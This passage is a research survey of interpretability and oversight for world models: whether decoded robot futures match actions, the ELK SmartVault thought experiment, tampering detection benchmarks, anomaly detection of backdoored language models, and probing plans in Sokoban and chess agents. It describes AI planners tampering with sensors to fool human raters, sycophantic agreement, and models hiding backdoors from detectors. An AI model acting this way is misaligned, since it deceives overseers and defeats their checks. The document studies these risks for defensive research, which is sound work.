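But neither intervention replaced one meaningful future with another. At half strength, the noise may leave the cup and its position recognisable, so the test doesn't show that the actions would stay the same if the future showed a bowl instead of the cup. Reversing the order may create a future unlike anything in the training data, and that unfamiliar input could cause some of the failures.

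A more direct test would run the model on the same scene with two instructions, "pick up the cup" and "pick up the bowl", and copy the future latent states from the bowl run into the cup run. If the arm then moved towards the bowl, those states would be guiding its choice of object. If it still moved towards the cup, a caption of the video decoded from those states would name the wrong target, even though the states were inside the robot's own network.

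### Videos that succeed and actions that fail

A generated video may influence the actions and still misrepresent what they will achieve. Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, compared the two outputs of a WAM called Cosmos3 while they fine-tuned it on recordings of a robot arm. The arm had to close a laptop, put a toy duck of a given colour in a basket, push a T-shaped block into position, and stack four cups. At four points during training, the researchers ran this test:

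1. Cosmos3 generated videos and actions from 20 starting situations, giving 100 pairs.
2. A separate world model, Ctrl-World, predicted the video that would result from each set of actions.
3. A classifier that knew the instruction judged whether the last frame of each video showed success.

The researchers trained neither Ctrl-World nor the classifier during the comparison. The share of Cosmos3's own videos that showed success rose from 18 to 50 per cent over fine-tuning, while the share for the predicted results of the accompanying actions stayed between 6 and 13 per cent. The gap was 41 percentage points at the last test.

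A VLM captioning Cosmos3's videos would have produced the caption "the robot closes the laptop" more and more often, and an observer could have taken this as a sign that the robot was learning the task. But by this measure, the network was mostly learning what a closed laptop looks like at the end of a video.

No robot moved in this test, so the size of the gap depends on Ctrl-World and the classifier. Ctrl-World may predict failure for actions that would have worked, and the classifier may misjudge generated images. On the real arm, the fine-tuned model succeeded in an average of 43.4 per cent of trials across the four tasks, compared with 6 to 13 per cent in the test. These rates are not directly comparable, because the real robot could choose new actions from real camera images. In the test, Cosmos3's video continued from its own earlier frames, so a success that appeared only in the video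 could cause errors at the next stage. Still, the 41-point gap probably overstates how often the video and the real result would disagree.

In another model, Cosmos Policy, imagined futures do seem to contain some information about what particular actions will achieve. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, a 2026 study of choosing between several candidate actions, trained probes to rank the candidates by outcome. Averaged over 11 test conditions, the correlation with the outcome was 0.19 for a probe of the imagined future, 0.15 for a probe of the real future, and 0.01 for the model's own value estimate.

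The Best-of-N study tested whether the imagined future was informative only because it reflected the candidate action. After the study removed everything that a probe of the action could explain, a correlation of 0.11 remained, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.17. The predicted consequences therefore added information that the action probe did not capture. But a correlation of 0.19 is weak, and it came from a probe of latent states. A VLM looking at the decoded frames might not find the same information.

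### Training the actions to match the video

Qiao and colleagues used the disagreement between Cosmos3's video and its actions to improve the robot. For each set of actions, they compared Cosmos3's video with Ctrl-World's prediction, pixel by pixel, and gave a higher reward when the two were closer. They added a reward for ending close to a photograph of the completed task. They kept both video predictors fixed and trained only the part of the network that outputs actions, so the model could earn more reward only by choosing different actions, not by generating video of an easier future.

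| Task on the real robot | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Close the laptop | 22.0% | 68.0% |
| Put the duck in the basket | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push the T-shaped block | 23.3% | 48.9% |
| Stack the cups | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Average | 43.4% | 75.1% |

The gap between imagined and executed success also narrowed. These trials used a real arm, so they don't share the weakness of the earlier comparison. They show that Cosmos3's videos contained useful guidance that its actions had not reflected.

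It is less clear how much of the gain came from matching the video, because the photograph of the completed task also provided guidance. The researchers tested the two rewards separately only on the laptop task, and scored that test with Ctrl-World and the classifier. All versions' scores rose at first and then fell. The researchers warn that these scores do not directly track performance on the real robot.

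After this training, a caption of the video should predict the arm's movements better, but the actions may still not depend on the video when the robot runs. The action part could have learned to produce the matching movements directly from the current image and the instruction, and then replacing the video would not change the arm's path. Repeating Tang and colleagues' reversal experiment on the model before and after training would show whether the actions had come to rely more on the video or only to resemble it.

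## SmartVault: facts the model knows and the camera does not record

A robot's generated video can match its later movements exactly and still omit something important, because it shows only what a camera would record. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a thought experiment around this kind of omission in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep powerful AI systems under human control.

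In the thought experiment, an AI system runs SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond from thieves. The system's world model, called the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and a planner searches for actions that would get a high rating. Many action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so the raters must rely on the footage.

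Some action sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief take the diamond but put a fake on the pedestal or make the camera show a picture of the untouched room. The predicted footage looks equally good for both kinds, so the planner may choose either.

Suppose the planner considers 1,000 sequences, of which 20 protect the diamond, 5 lose it but tamper with the camera so that the footage looks good, and the rest lose it on camera. A planner that picks at random among the 25 with good footage has a 1 in 5 chance of picking one that tampers. Against better thieves, perhaps only one sequence protects the diamond, and the chance rises to 5 in 6. The planner therefore becomes more likely to choose tampering as the diamond gets harder to protect.

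### Two latent states, one video

Let z₁ be the predictor's latent state when it expects the diamond to stay, and z₂ its latent state when it expects a thief to swap the diamond for a perfect fake. A flawless decoder D produces the same video v from both:

D(z₁) = D(z₂) = v

A captioner C that receives only frames outputs C(v) in both cases. If it chooses its words partly at random, any given caption has the same probability in both cases. In the invented example, the most that a captioner could correctly report is an 80 per cent chance that the diamond is safe, and it would have to report this for all 25 sequences.

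When MuZero's decoder failed to draw the ball in Breakout, a better decoder might have restored it. In SmartVault, the decoded frames are already correct, because the camera will record a diamond.

The predictor may not have information about the theft either. If a screen will cover the camera, an efficient predictor might compute only what the screen will show, and not where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues limit the problem to cases where the model clearly has the information, for example when it predicts a diamond on camera because it predicts the swap. They call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK.

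### A reporter and two ways to train it wrongly or rightly

The proposed remedy is a reporter, an additional output network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the raters can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use people's answers about situations simple enough for them to be sure. But this training could produce either of two reporters:

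- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes the predicted footage and the actions, and outputs what a person would conclude from them.

The following cases show why training may not separate them.

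| Case | Real outcome | Human label: is the diamond there? | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters | Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief fails to open the case | Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief carries the diamond out in view | Stolen | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens and takes it | Stolen | No | No | No |
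| In use: a perfect fake replaces it between two frames | Stolen | No reliable label | Yes | No |

As with the two goals in CoinRun, both reporters fit the training data equally well, so the network may learn either. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator reproduces all five mistakes, while the direct translator disagrees with those five labels and so has a higher training error.

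Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure. They do not claim that training would always produce the human simulator, and a method they reject might still work on most real systems.

Better labels help up to a point. A person could operate the vault, invent a trick that would fool other people, and then label the outcome truthfully. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough viewer, who checks for all 100 software flaws a person might exploit, would match the operator's labels. It would still miss a trick based on physics that no person understands.

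AI assistants might teach people the missing physics, but Christiano and colleagues argue that training assistants to explain everything the predictor has learned could take far more computation than training the predictor.

### Captioners that learn from human descriptions

Like the reporter, FOREWARN's captioner reads latent states and learned from people's descriptions of what the robot did. Such training can correct a captioner that mistakes the middle of a bag for its edge, as long as the person writing the label can see where the gripper closed.

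Training a captioner on human labels cannot correct an error that the labels share. Suppose that in 1 per cent of recordings the gripper holds a cup by a loose lid, but the camera shows what looks like a firm grip on the cup. If every annotator writes "the robot holds the cup firmly", training penalises the captioner each time it uses the latent state to describe the loose lid correctly. More labels of the same kind would only strengthen the penalty. Similarly, if annotators routinely add "to clear the table" because that is why a person would move a cup, the captioner learns to repeat their guess about the robot's purpose.

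An annotator with other information can label things the frames don't show. Someone who watches the whole recording sees the cup fall a minute later and can then label the earlier grip as loose. A force sensor in the gripper could supply the same label sooner. Training on these labels rewards a captioner for using information in the latent state that the frames lack. Failures that neither the annotator nor the sensor can detect remain unlabeled, so a captioner could finish training without learning to report them.

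Harris, Corra and colleagues (*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, 2026) tried to reduce the problem by telling the model how good its feedback was. They trained a language model to judge a user's answers to one-digit additions. The model received a reward of s for agreeing with a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting it. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The test prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed, a kind the model had never encountered in training.

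After training with these descriptions, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6 per cent of the time, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without them. The method worked in six of nine training runs, and in the other three the model kept agreeing with users.

For captions, the equivalent would be to state what each annotator could see, then ask for the caption that an annotator with access to every relevant fact would write. But the addition task was easier than SmartVault in one respect, because the reward still favoured the right answer whenever s was below 1. The training data therefore included evidence that truth and agreement differ. SmartVault's labels include no such evidence for tampering that people cannot detect.

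### More cameras and hidden cameras

A second camera behind the pedestal might show the swap, and a scale might show that the fake is too light. Christiano and colleagues consider such independent sensors worthwhile, but a capable enough planner could find actions that fool all of them. The owners would then have to keep adding sensors to catch tampering by their own security system.

A more careful version keeps some sensors secret. The predictor never has to forecast their readings, but the people who write the labels can see them. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* argues that a reporter could learn to infer the secret readings too and output what a person would conclude from all the readings. Such a reporter would be a better human simulator, but it would still fail if the tampering fooled every sensor.

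Another option is to run an experiment afterwards, such as X-raying the pedestal. But an AI system asked for an experiment that reveals tampering could propose one that creates the evidence. Such an experiment might be detectable by its length, if exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than staging new tampering. The Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. An attempt of 200 steps takes 10 to undo, so a short experiment exposes it. An attempt of 2,200 steps takes 210 to undo, which is longer than a fresh 200-step attempt, so more thorough tampering would look less suspicious under this test.

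Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that uses the gap between frames. Over a series of attempts, a thief raises a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. The direct translator's answer stays the same because the thief takes the diamond every time. The human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe" on the first attempt in which the camera misses the screen going up. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the latent state barely changes.

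The counterexample is a predictor whose latent state works like a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to one sentence barely changes the list but greatly changes what it describes, so a truthful reporter's answers would also change greatly.

Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary with the latent state even when the footage stays the same. One might check a captioner of latent states in a similar way. But a reporter could pass by using the latent state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage. A stricter check would test whether its answers change in the right direction, which requires some cases with known outcomes.

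### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids asking the reporter a question. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests collecting cases in which the diamond certainly stayed in the vault, finding out how the predictor's internal computation produces a diamond on camera in those cases, and then checking whether the same mechanism produces it for a new plan.

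Let f(x) be the predictor's confidence that the camera will show a diamond in situation x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new situation x*, the method asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among the trusted cases. Normally, the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same undisturbed object. After a swap, it stays the same because a thief studied the diamond and built a copy. Even a copy correct to the last atom would count as an anomaly, because the diamond's atoms normally stay in place through small disturbances, not because someone rebuilt the arrangement after a large one.

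This could let a display show a decoded rollout with the caption "the diamond remains in the vault" and a warning that the prediction arose in an unusual way. The viewer would then know not to trust the frames, but would not know what had happened to the diamond.

The proposal requires a precise definition of an explanation and a practical way to find one in a large network, and the Alignment Research Center had neither when it published the idea. A detector also has to ignore harmless new situations. If a guard moves the diamond to a new pedestal, the predictor may process the scene differently even though nobody has stolen anything.

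The natural abstractions hypothesis offers a more optimistic view. It holds that "diamond" is a useful summary for any system that predicts many frames, because one fact about the diamond helps predict how it looks in all of them. A tiny scratch, for example, should appear in every later frame that shows the diamond. A network that learned such summaries would probably represent the diamond in a form close to the human concept, and the direct translator could then be simple to learn.

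The predictor would also represent an imperfect fake as a separate object. If the scratch in the early frames gave no information about the later frames, the predictor would be representing the two diamonds as different objects.

Researchers cannot yet rely on this, because the mathematics yields one summary that mixes the diamond, the wall and the lighting, and they still need a way to separate them. The predictor might also track the diamond in a form that people do not use, which Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. For instance, a network that represents only atoms has no single number for whether the diamond is there, so someone would have to find the combination that corresponds to it.

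### Python vaults and tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond object in a list called the vault, and a protector and a robber then run code that can change the list. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one program, the protector rewrites the shine and print measurements to give the expected results, and the robber then replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock.

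The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements, using 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 others for which it received the measurements but not whether the diamond was still there. In 10 per cent of those others, all three measurements indicated that the diamond was present when it was gone. The task was to distinguish these programs from the ones where the diamond was still there.

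Each method's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the SmartVault example, any frame captioner would score 0.5, because the real and fake successes look the same.

The best method trained a probe on the model's latent states in cases of failed tampering, where one measurement indicated a diamond and another did not, which meant that something had interfered. When the researchers applied this probe to programs where all the measurements agreed, it reached an AUROC of 0.93. A probe that looked for latent states unlike those of the trusted successes reached 0.91. The paper is inconsistent about the gap between these probes and one trained on the true outcomes, calling it small in some places and large in another.

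Extra sensors can be useful even if none of them catches every theft, because their disagreements can supply examples of tampering without anyone labelling them. However, an agent trained to avoid suspicion would produce few failed tampering attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues used fixed programs and did not train anything to evade the probes. On another of their four datasets, where a wrong function could pass all its tests, no method beat simple baselines.

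### Detectors since 2025

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a wider range of detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. The detectors learned from easy questions with correct answers, then had to flag answers that used the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

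| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The figures are AUROCs. Both models had learned the faulty rule on all three tasks, so there was something to detect. The result for city populations is hard to interpret because the correct answer was always "true" in the easy questions and never in the hard ones. The sentiment task had no such extreme imbalance, and the average detector still did no better than chance on it.

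The best detector's score also overstates the performance to expect in practice, because someone without labelled examples of tampering would not know which detector to pick. Combining several may not help much, because detectors that read activations, the numbers inside the network, tended to fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful when little is at stake but are not ready for high-stakes decisions.

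*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports much better results with a method that does not depend on activation patterns. The researchers gave language models backdoors, hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. With a simple trigger, all the methods eventually exceeded an AUROC of 0.94. In a harder case, two detectors that read activations were close to chance, while the new method was close to perfect. It also worked perfectly on a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read latent states.

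This is the strongest evidence so far that detection can survive deliberate evasion, but the model was evading other detectors, not this one. Backdoors are also easier to detect than sensor tampering, because researchers install a backdoor as a distinct second mechanism, whereas a predictor may forecast real and fake diamonds using mostly the same computation.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) bears on whether a model has the missing fact at all. It adapts a criminal-investigation test for signs that a suspect recognises a detail of the crime, looking instead for a recognition signal in a language model's activations. The signal revealed knowledge that models concealed in their answers. After training that removed the knowledge, the signal fell to the level seen for items the models did not know. The signal also plays a causal role, since steering the activations along the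 same direction changed the models' answers.

A test of this kind might distinguish a SmartVault predictor that represents the theft from one that computes only what the screen will show. It would be harder to build than a test for a language model, which learns from human text and already uses human concepts, because a video predictor may not use those concepts.

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers have tested such elicitation techniques on models that were not built to resist them. High scores may therefore overstate how well the techniques would work on a system rewarded during training for passing inspection.

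All these experiments used language models and text, not world models that predict camera images. The Alignment Research Center has described a small test that would be closer. In a grid world, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in view of two cameras, and a robot can push the diamond and some coloured rocks before a robber wakes up. The model predicts the colour each camera will report and the weight on the plate. A plan could trap the robber, or push diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate.

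An engineer could add a decoder for the two cameras and caption its frames. The captions would be the same for both plans, so the engineer could then test whether a probe of the latent state tells the plans apart. The organisation expects ordinary training to solve this version, because in such a simple world the human simulator has no obvious advantage over the direct translator. A successful probe would show that the fact can be read from a world model's latent state, but it would be weak evidence about a predictor whose methods people cannot follow.

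## Sokoban agents: a plan found by probes and tested by intervention

Bush and colleagues tested whether an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban held information about a plan, and whether that information affected its behaviour. The second test matters because finding information with a probe, such as the stolen diamond in a predictor's latent state, does not show that any action depends on it. The agent has no explicit world model or image decoder, so it produces no imagined frames to caption, but the researchers could still read its plan and change it.

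### The puzzle and the agent

In Sokoban, a character moves around walls on an 8-by-8 grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. The character cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Working out several pushes in advance therefore helps.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with a memory. It learned the game from rewards and was not trained to predict future boards. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, the network updates all these numbers three times, in steps called ticks.

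### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues guessed in advance what a plan might consist of and defined two concepts:

- Agent Approach Direction is the direction in which the agent will be moving the next time it steps onto a given square.
- Box Push Direction is the direction in which the agent will push the next box that it pushes off a given square.

Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right, and never, which means the event won't happen again in that episode. If the agent is going to push a box right twice and then up, the box's first two squares are labeled "right" and the third is labeled "up". At one point the paper defines the first concept by the side the agent comes from, but its figures use the direction of movement.

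For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe that gives label k the score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square, and wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. The probe outputs the label with the highest score. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board itself.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always choosing it. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines how many of a probe's answers for a label are correct with how many true cases it finds. Averaging their scores over the five labels gives these results, where 1 is perfect:

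| Concept and squares the probe could read | Agent's latent state, by layer | Board only |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction, nine squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction, one square | 0.87–0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction, nine squares | 0.94–0.95 | 0.52 |

The baseline addresses a known weakness of probes. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that a large probe may learn the task itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the network. A probe with 160 weights that reads one square can hardly solve a Sokoban level.

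The comparison is still somewhat unequal, because the latent state at one square can contain information from the whole board, while the baseline receives only the squares themselves. A larger model given the whole board might also predict the agent's route. But the high scores show that the agent has already computed much of this information and stored it at the relevant square.

### How the plan changes with more computation

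The researchers drew the probe's predictions as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked its way to another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route that left the corridor open.

The researchers tested whether extra computation improves the plan by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. Over these 15 extra ticks of computation, the decoded plan became a better predictor of what the agent later did.

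They also built levels in which an obvious first push would block a corridor that had another box and target at its far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time. When it was 14 squares long, the agent needed three moves of waiting to reach that rate. This is expected if the agent extends its plan a few squares at a time, and the plan must reach the corridor's entrance before the agent can discover the problem.

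The agent formed routes even when the researchers had removed its character from the board, although it sometimes lost them after many steps. It couldn't move on these boards, so the arrows weren't just a forecast of its behaviour.

Bush and colleagues interpret the revisions as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, but examples of changing arrows do not show how it evaluates them. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, searched a similar agent for a number representing the value of each plan and could not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

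### Writing in a different plan

Bush and colleagues then changed the plan inside the network. For a given square, they replaced the latent state g with

g′ = g + wₖ

which pushes the latent state towards label k. The board that the agent observed stayed the same.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short option. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for a direction at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

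As a control, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits matter as a comparison because they sometimes diverted the agent too, and their success rates varied widely between random probes. The evidence is therefore strongest for the agent's path in all layers and the box's route in layer 3, and weaker for the box's route in layer 1.

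These results support a claim about the agent's plan. The researchers chose the new route in advance and wrote it into the latent state, and the agent followed it to a solution. When they decoded the edited state, the arrows usually showed the new route continuing beyond the squares they had edited, so the agent had filled in the rest of the plan.

### Encoded information and used information

A probe alone cannot support this conclusion, because a network can contain information that it does not use. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, p and q, and the actor moves right when p is positive and left when it is negative. In all the recorded data, q happens to equal p, so a probe that reads only q predicts every move correctly. But if an engineer changes only q, from 1 to −1, the probe's prediction switches to "left" while the agent still moves right.

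*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the limitations of probing, which researchers first used widely on language models. For Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues included the distinction in their definition of a plan. A simple model must be able to predict future actions from the latent state, and editing that state must change the actions as the model predicts.

They tested this on hard levels, where the edit had to change a single move. The table gives the F1 score as a percentage. Because the agent often would not make pushes that would obviously have made the level unsolvable, they also reported a best case, which counts an edit as successful if it worked for at least one of the alternative directions.

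| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probes for the next box and the agent's direction both predict fairly well, the first slightly better, but editing either has little effect. A caption based on these two probes could often be correct about what the agent will do next without describing anything its choice depends on.

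The low figure for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the success rates above 90 per cent that Bush and colleagues found. In their levels, the agent could choose its path freely, and they edited several squares at every step. In a hard level, many of the agent's movements follow from the push it is making, so changing only its path may have no effect.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan more directly. The DRC's layers have 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected them all by hand and identified 59 that hold planned routes. In one of these, for example, a high number at a square means that a box there will go right.

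Editing these channels changed the agent's next action more often than editing through probes. The success rate for box movements was 86.3 per cent with the channels and 82.5 per cent with the probes. For agent movements, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, like q in the example.

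They also erased what the channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still lowered it by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference.

### When an edit breaks the network

An edited latent state may be unlike any the network produces by itself, and the network's behaviour may then change because the edit has disrupted the network. When Bush and colleagues scaled their vectors up too far, the edits succeeded less often. Editing more squares of the long route made success more likely when the vectors were weak but less likely when they were strong.

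Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2024 work by making the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

where h is the latent state and p is the probe's list of weights. If the score is already above α, the latent state stays the same. High values of α still caused random actions. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead. They suggest that editing only one square leaves contradictory information at the others.

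The best evidence that the interventions do more than disrupt the agent comes from 200 further levels that Bush and colleagues built, in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor. The agent normally solved none of them without waiting first. When the researchers wrote into the network a step that a longer search would have found, such as entering the corridor, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. A damaged network might take a longer path by accident, but damage is unlikely to make it better at solving a puzzle.

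In layer 2, writing in the agent's step into the corridor worked well, but writing in the box's new direction did no better than a random edit. So a failed edit in one layer is weak evidence that the agent has no plan, because the relevant information may be in another layer or take another form.

### Competing routes and the reason for a choice

The path channels also contain routes that the agent rejects. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, the channels showed both at first. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so the slightly stronger route soon eliminated the other. When the 2025 team removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes remained. To see a rejected route, an investigator would have to record the channels before it disappeared, whereas MuZero's explicit search tree keeps numbers for each branch.

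The researchers also tested why the agent abandons a route. The agent extends routes forward from boxes and backward from targets. When a route runs into a wall, the network produces negative numbers there, which spread back along the route and weaken it. In one large level, the researchers made the numbers near a wall positive. The agent then kept a route that went through the wall and failed to find the correct one. A caption such as "the agent abandoned this route because a wall blocks it" would therefore have causal support.

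They repeated the edit at suitable moments in 512 levels. It stopped the neighbouring part of the route from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9 per cent in channels for the next few moves. Negative numbers in these short-range channels also help the network choose between routes and avoid bad pushes, so a route can disappear there for reasons other than a wall.

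Another experiment shows how a plausible reason can be wrong. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move and normally takes the shorter of two routes, so a VLM might write that it "chose this route because it is shorter". The researchers started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose signal was stronger when it arrived. When the researchers left the longer route three squares short instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

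The network therefore seems to select a route that connects early and strongly, without comparing lengths. It usually selects shorter routes because they take fewer ticks to complete. The penalty for each move may explain why training produced this mechanism.

Parts of the choice remain unexplained. The agent sometimes switches between boxes partway through a plan, and moving its starting position by one square can change which route it picks. The researchers found the same main mechanisms in four more networks of this design, but they studied only Sokoban.

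An agent's goal is also easier to identify in Sokoban than in most tasks, because every level requires boxes to reach targets. In CoinRun, the same kind of edit might confirm that an agent planned to run right and jump a gap without showing whether it was heading for the coin or the end of the level.

### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers have also found evidence that a much larger system, not built for such experiments, represents future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They switched off the program's search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

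The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that changed the move Leela chose but had little effect on the weaker version. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the altered board.

The square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Doing the same to the most important of the 61 unrelated squares lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

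The researchers also found a connection that carries information from this future square back to the square of the first move. Cutting that connection alone lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the player's next move after the reply with 92 per cent accuracy.

Replacing activations with those from another real board is less likely to put the network in a strange state than adding an artificial vector, though mixing two boards is still unusual. But the test mostly shows that information on the future square is necessary. The Sokoban edits went further because they inserted a particular alternative plan, and the agent then acted as predicted.

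Jenner and colleagues tested only the best line of play, so their results don't show whether Leela compares that line with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it does so depends strongly on the position.

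Look-ahead may also fail to determine the final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where Leela "forgets" the correct move, and argues that learned preferences override look-ahead. If so, a caption could correctly describe a future the network represents and still give the wrong explanation for its move.

### Running the test on a decoded future

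The same approach could test a caption of decoded frames. Director is a convenient example because its worker receives a latent goal that a decoder can draw. Suppose that the decoded goal shows a balloon on the left, and the caption reads "the agent plans to go to the left balloon". An engineer could test this in four steps:

1. Train a probe to read from ordinary latent states which balloon the agent is next to.
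2. Predict the results of an edit before making it. The new picture should show the right balloon, and the worker should turn right.
3. Make the smallest edit to the goal that changes the probe's answer, then decode the goal and let the worker act.
4. Repeat the test with random edits of the same size, and with edits to details such as the wall's texture.

The picture and the action can respond differently:

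| Picture changes as predicted | Action changes as predicted | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The action depends on the feature in the picture, so the plan claim has support |
| Yes | No | The decoder uses the feature, but the worker ignores it |
| No | Yes | The worker uses information that the decoder does not draw |
| No | No | The edit missed the relevant information, or neither network uses it |

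A second version of the test would replace the goal with one that Director had set in another episode. This avoids artificial latent states, but it may change several features at once. If both versions give the same result, disruption is a less likely explanation.

A trained DreamerV3 acts without a rollout, so the engineer would have to edit the current latent state instead of an imagined future one.

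Suppose a robot controlled by such an agent can pass a table on either side. The engineer would look for the part of the current latent state that predicts which side the robot will take, and reverse that part. The decoded picture of the present should stay the same, the robot should turn the other way, and a new rollout should show it passing on the other side. If the table moves in the picture of the present, the edit has changed the agent's representation of its surroundings. The robot might then turn only to avoid the table's new position, which would not be evidence of a plan.

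The new rollout is only partly independent evidence, because the edited actor also chooses the actions in it. The first real action and the unchanged picture of the present are therefore more informative checks.

Finding the right feature will usually be harder than in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues could choose sensible concepts in advance because the game has a few simple rules and the agent stores information about each square in a matching place. A robot's plan may depend on force, timing or a combination of facts with no simple name. Captions could suggest features to test, but an edit based on the wrong feature would fail even if the robot had a plan.
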